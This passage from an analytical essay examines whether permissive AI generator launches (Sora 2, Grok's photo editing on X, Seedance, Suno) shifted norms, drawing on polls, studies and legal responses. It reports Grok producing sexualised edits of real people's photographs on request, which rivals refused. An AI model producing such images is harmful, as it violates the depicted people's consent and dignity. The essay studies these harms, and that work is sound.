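The two expectations can also conflict. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which one player decides how to split money with another. When the expectations conflicted, players' choices followed what they believed others did more than what they believed others approved of. Sharing money in a laboratory is very different from undressing someone in a photograph, but if the result carries over, Grok's public replies on X matter a good deal because they showed everyone what other people were doing.

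| Group | Evidence of a shift in what they expect others to do | Evidence of a shift in what they expect others to approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | Companies drop limits because they expect rivals to launch without them | Investors, app stores and licensors stop penalising such launches |
| Users | More people believe that their friends make or watch fakes | More people believe that their friends wouldn't mind |
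| Lawmakers | Legislators expect other countries to leave the practice alone | Legislators expect voters to tolerate it |

### Did one launch loosen the next?

Seedance 2.0 launched four months after Sora 2 with looser rules on depicting real people. OpenAI had tried to check that each user's cameo showed that user, while the first famous Seedance clip showed two living film stars who had not consented.

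That sequence is weak evidence of imitation. ByteDance must have done much of the work on the model before Sora 2 came out, the release began with a test in China, and no public document shows anyone at ByteDance treating Sora as permission. But OpenAI added its character filter in three days and ByteDance had four months, so the reaction to Sora did not persuade ByteDance to launch with a good filter.

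The table compares launches from Sora 2 onwards, taken from the cases in earlier sections.

| Launch | Starting default | Had the owner or the person shown agreed first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Characters open until the owner objected; living people's faces closed | No for characters, yes for faces |
| OpenAI's Custom Voices, wider access from December 2025 | Approved customers only | Yes, in a recorded phrase |
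| Photo editing by Grok on X, December 2025 | Users could edit strangers' photographs | No |
| Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | Few effective limits on characters or film stars | No |
| Sora's photo feature, March 2026 | Family and friends allowed, with extra limits | Only on the user's word |
| Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, July 2026 | Reportedly stronger copyright filters | No licence from the studios |
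| Suno v6, September 2026 | Licensed recordings and capped downloads | Yes for the licensed recordings, though two labels dispute what else v6 learned from |

The defaults don't get steadily looser or tighter. ByteDance and Suno set stricter defaults for later launches after their own earlier ones had brought threats or lawsuits. OpenAI relaxed its rule for faces six months after Sora 2, which had drawn its loudest complaints over characters. These cases suggest that companies learn much more from their own trouble than from anyone else's, but the evidence is only seven launches, chosen partly because they caused disputes.

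The behavior of Grok's competitors in January 2026 is the best test of whether permissiveness spread. Grok's downloads had jumped, which gave any competitor that thought the old restraint had ended a reason to copy it. Instead, rival systems refused the kind of request that Grok accepted in Reuters' tests. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and asks how low the industry will set its moral standards. Former employees' accounts support much of this argument about xAI, but the rivals' refusals are evidence against extending it to the whole industry.

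Some restrictions have loosened more slowly. OpenAI's image generators used to block public figures, but in March 2025 the company began allowing images of adult public figures unless they opted out. This was six months before Sora 2, so the Sora launch can't have caused the change. The change may, however, have made an opt-out for characters seem like a small step to the people planning Sora.

Licences are the main evidence of movement the other way. They have spread through music, but in video Disney's licence ended with Sora, and the Motion Picture Association's memorandum with ByteDance licenses nothing. Opt-in has spread mostly where one owner can license a large catalogue, which leaves out independent cartoonists. Companies had accepted opt-in for faces and voices in principle before Sora 2, but it is unclear how seriously they check for consent.

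Companies get mixed signals about whether a permissive launch is acceptable. Investors more than doubled Suno's valuation while record labels were suing it. Believe refused to distribute Suno's songs until the two companies made a deal, and Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store. A founder could reasonably conclude that investors will forgive a permissive launch and that business partners will eventually penalize it.

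Companies also show little sign of having learned to add restrictions faster. X took about as long to add its first restriction in January 2026 as ElevenLabs did three years earlier.

### What users say about sexual fakes

The largest early survey, reported in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), predates all these video and photo-editing launches. It covered 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Respondents considered deepfake pornography harmful, although many knew little about it. About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% said they had made, shared or otherwise been involved in producing such material. Because people in countries with specific laws still reported doing this, the researchers concluded that the laws were an inadequate deterrent. A single survey can't establish that, since the rate might have been higher without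 the laws.

People condemn some uses of fakes less than others. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine fakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed making such fakes and opposed sharing them even more, but some were more accepting of people who seek them out. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave short fictional scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged fakes of an intimate partner more harshly than fakes of a celebrity, and fakes made for distribution more harshly than fakes made for private use.

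These exceptions matter because shared model variants usually depict celebrities, and use becomes private when a company moves a function from a public feed into an app. People seem to object strongly to hurting someone they know, but less to using a famous stranger's face.

Far more people view sexual deepfakes than make them. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study with the same number of respondents in the same three countries. In that study, 18% of respondents had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, including 29% of men and 8% of women, while 3.2% had created, shared or threatened to share them. The most common explanation people gave for sharing the images was that it was fun or a joke. The researchers described a "seeming normalization of consuming these images".

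The 1.8% from 2023 and this 3.2% don't show a trend in abuse, because the two surveys covered different countries and used different recruiters and questions. One survey also can't show "normalization", which implies a change over time. But the 18% does show a large audience in countries where most people condemn the material.

Question wording can move the results even more. In November 2025, Crest Advisory (2025) reported that about a quarter of 1,700 people in England and Wales either found making, selling, sharing and watching non-consensual sexual deepfakes legally and morally acceptable or were neutral. Two months later, YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* found that only 5% thought AI companies should be allowed to produce "undressed" images of adults.

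Opinion almost certainly did not swing that far in two months. Crest's figure combines neutral and approving answers to a question about what individuals do. YouGov asked what companies may offer, and someone who is indifferent to other people's private habits can still want the tool banned. The police chiefs reported Crest's result in NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) as one in four people feeling there was "nothing wrong with" the practice or feeling neutral. A reader could easily remember only the "nothing wrong with" part.

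Two YouGov polls, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), with 1,133 respondents, and *AI Usage* (2026), with 1,082, asked Americans the same question. "Undressed" here means wearing underwear, lingerie or a bikini, but not nude.

| Should AI tools be allowed to generate this? | United States, 8–10 January 2026 | United States, 1–5 April 2026 | Britain, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Undressed" images of real adults | 9% yes, 80% no | 11% yes, 76% no | 5% yes, 87% no |
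| "Undressed" images of children | 4% yes, 90% no | 4% yes, 90% no | 1% yes, 96% no |
| Realistic images of public figures | 18% yes, 63% no | 21% yes, 59% no | 12% yes, 72% no |

### Voices, actors and characters

Americans also want control over their own voices and faces. In August 2025, a month before Sora 2 launched, Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* (2025) reported that 84% of respondents agreed that people should be protected from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and likeness. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the question didn't cover whether that protection should extend to parody.

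Public opinion of AI in film depends on how much of a person the AI replaces. In YouGov's April poll, 55% of Americans found it unacceptable for filmmakers to re-create dead actors with AI, and 20% found it acceptable. A larger share, 71%, found it unacceptable to replace all the actors with AI characters. But 55% accepted AI dubbing into other languages, and 28% objected.

Pollsters seem to have asked much less often whether fans should be allowed to generate Pikachu or SpongeBob. The best evidence on that question is still the behaviour of Sora's first users, who made such videos in large numbers and complained when they couldn't. Yet in October 2025, weeks after the app reached the top of the App Store, YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* found that Americans disapproved of online videos made with AI tools by 62% to 23%. Sora could be popular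 despite this disapproval because an app needs only a small part of the population to top a download chart.

### Attitudes before and after a launch

No study appears to have asked people, both before and after a permissive launch, what they thought others did and approved of, though several comparisons come close.

YouGov's two American polls in the table both followed the Grok scandal. Opposition to "undressed" images of adults fell from 80% to 76% between them, which could reflect fading outrage or growing acceptance. But the drop could also be chance, because each respondent in April saw only 10 of the 15 items, and samples of that size can differ by about five points through chance alone.

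A more general question, about AI's effects on society, does have a baseline. In April 2025, 41% of Americans expected those effects to be negative and 36% expected them to be positive, according to YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025). By October the figures were 48% and 29%, and in January 2026 they were 49% and 26%. Most of the rise in pessimism therefore came before the Grok scandal. Sora 2 came out shortly before the October poll, but Americans also heard plenty of other AI news in the six months between the April and October polls. The share wanting more regulation hardly changed, from 73% in April to 74% in October.

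The Grok scandal seems not to have changed British opinion of Elon Musk or X. YouGov found that 73% of Britons had an unfavourable view of Musk, about the same as in September, and that views of X were close to those of a year before. Musk was already so unpopular that his ratings had little room to fall.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* has a proper before-and-after design, but it covers behaviour, and the event is a law. Its researchers counted weekly posts on three sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what would have happened anyway with a synthetic control, an artificial comparison built from the sites' other sections. After the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and the largest deepfake forum closed a week later, posting of sexual fakes stayed at or above the estimate on every site. On one site the increase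 began before either event, so the closure can't explain all of it. The forum's users may also care more about each other's approval than the general public's, which a poll of all adults would miss.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the photo-editing launch, while most of their neighbours did not. Repeated surveys in both groups of countries could have shown whether exposure changed opinions, but nobody seems to have run them.

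### From scandal to law

Scandals do produce rules, but lawmakers usually had a text ready.

| Event | What followed | What already existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | FCC ruling on AI voices in February | An FCC proceeding opened in 2023 |
| Sexual fakes of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | The DEFIANCE bill, introduced that month and still not law | State laws and earlier federal bills on intimate images |
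| Grok's edited photographs, January 2026 | Britain brought its offence of creating such images into force | Parliament had passed the offence in 2025 |
| Grok's edited photographs, January 2026 | The European Union's nudification ban, adopted in July | A November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, without the ban |

American legislators had been working on intimate images for more than a decade before Grok. By 2023, 48 states had laws on the subject, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national one. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, so neither Sora 2 nor the photo-editing scandal prompted it. The Senate approved the DEFIANCE bill in 2024 and again in January 2026, when attention to the Grok scandal evidently sped it up, but the House has still not passed it.

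Britain reacted faster because it had less left to do. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026) supported the government's decision that month to treat making and sharing such images as a "priority offence", which platforms must guard against in advance. Ministers also had public support. In Ipsos' *Social media polling January 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,088 British adults from 16 to 19 January, 77% backed making it illegal to create or request the images, 73% backed large fines for platforms that allow users to share them, and 67% backed banning such platforms from the country. Ipsos first reminded respondents that people had made such images of adults and children, which probably raised the figures. Among women, 72% supported a platform ban, compared with 62% of men.

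The European ban is the strongest evidence that a permissive launch leads to stricter law than a careful one would have. The Commission's November proposal was meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act, but it ended up including a new prohibition. A ban on tools built for nudification might well have come anyway, since campaigners had long complained about them, and British ministers announced a similar plan in December 2025, before X launched its photo editing. But such a ban might not have covered a general chatbot. The European Union's additional rule, on systems without reasonable safeguards, does cover general chatbots, and Grok is the obvious reason to want it.

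That rule applies to every company, including those that already refused such requests. Complying probably takes them little extra work, because it requires safeguards that match the state of the art, and a company whose filters work well already comes close to that standard. A company can't prevent a stricter law by being careful, since one careless competitor is enough to provoke it.

The argument has two problems, however. The first is that the new law is still looser than what the public says it wants. In YouGov's polling, 80% of Americans and 87% of Britons opposed letting AI tools make pictures of people in underwear or bikinis without nudity, and the European ban leaves out most such pictures. The second problem is enforcement. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions or should vigorously enforce the rules it already has. The Commission has fined X under the Digital Services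 Act, but over matters other than Grok. If nobody enforces a strict law, companies might even learn that they can ignore the next one.

Regulators are also applying existing data protection law in new ways. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* argues that the scandal changed how European authorities framed the problem, from harmful content that needs moderation to possibly unlawful processing of personal data. Ireland's data protection regulator is investigating whether X built in privacy protection from the design stage and assessed the risks beforehand, as European data protection law requires. Britain's data regulator opened a similar case. If these duties were applied to a generator, a permissive launch would be a breach on the day of release, even if no one had complained. The shift had already begun in Italy, where the regulator adopted measures on deepfakes in December 2025.

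In copyright, by contrast, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 led to letters, a short-lived licence and a memorandum, but no statute. The Supreme Court's Cox decision, the main change in American copyright law in the following months, made technology companies safer from claims over what their users do. Studios can sue or bargain for themselves, which gives legislators less reason to hurry.

### Do launches wear norms down, provoke a defence or reveal old wishes?

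People who think permissive launches weaken norms can point to Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic analysed more than 40 million images posted on the site and found that the share it rated unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Earlier research had found that such images got more engagement. Wagner and Cetinic see signs of a self-reinforcing process, in which popular sexual images encourage people to make more of them and the site becomes less welcoming to everyone else.

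The share of sexual images on Civitai could rise even if users' views didn't change. People who wanted landscapes or logos could increasingly use easy hosted generators, many of which refuse sexual requests, leaving Civitai to those who couldn't get what they wanted elsewhere. Newer models also made better pictures of people. And most sexual images on the site may not show a real person, so a rise in them is weak evidence of whether users care about consent.

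The opposite claim is that a shocking launch provokes people to defend the norm. Polls offer little evidence that such a launch increases opposition, because most respondents already condemned sexual fakes in 2023. When 80 or 90% of people oppose something, a scandal can't add many more. But it can get people to act on a view they already hold, and in January 2026 legislators, regulators and Apple all did so within weeks. In Bicchieri's terms, their response is better evidence that the norm was still in force than that the launch had strengthened it.

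Others argue that launches only reveal what people already wanted. This view is supported by evidence that a small share of users commit most of the abuse. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image, and confirmed about 3% as sexualised edits that a user had explicitly asked for. Only 839 users, or 4.2% of those requesting images, asked for these edits. The fifth of them who did so more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth of all cases.

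The small group of persistent offenders looks more like people who already wanted such images than a sign that society had changed. But X had already added a paywall and a filter by then, which would have removed casual users first. In late December, about half of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire. The two figures use different definitions, so they don't measure the size of the fall, but many more people clearly took part when it was free and easy. If the launch had only revealed what people already wanted, the people who stopped would presumably have moved to another tool, but nobody has tracked whether they did.

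The timing of the surge is also hard to explain by existing demand alone. Requests rose sharply after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. The model and the price were the same as the day before, but the platform's owner had now treated the edits as a joke. X had introduced the editing feature only two days earlier, so some of the rise would have come anyway as people discovered it. Even so, the surge is the best evidence in any of these cases that a company's own behaviour, apart from its software, can affect what users think is acceptable.

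On the available evidence, a permissive launch quickly changes what a minority does but has not visibly changed what the majority says it approves of. Behaviour can still get worse for some time while opinions hold steady, if people follow what others do more than what others approve of, as in the money-sharing experiment. A survey asking people how many of their friends they think have made or watched a fake would be a better early warning than another poll on whether doing so is wrong.

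### What else changed at the same time

Models improved throughout this period, and making a convincing picture became free for many users. Either change could produce more fakes without any change in norms. More people were also using the tools, though polls differ on how fast use grew. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24% of Americans had used AI to create images, up from 16% in April 2025. YouGov found a rise from 29% to 31% over about the same year for creating or editing images. Without a consistent measure of growth in ordinary use, an estimate of how much abuse has grown beyond it would be very rough.

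Politics also changed. The US government became more hostile to European regulation of American platforms, and Musk became a partisan figure, so people's answers about Grok may partly reflect their opinions of him. In YouGov's January poll, 85% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed "undressed" images of real adults, compared with 73% of Trump voters. The gap between women and men was about as large, at 86% and 73%.
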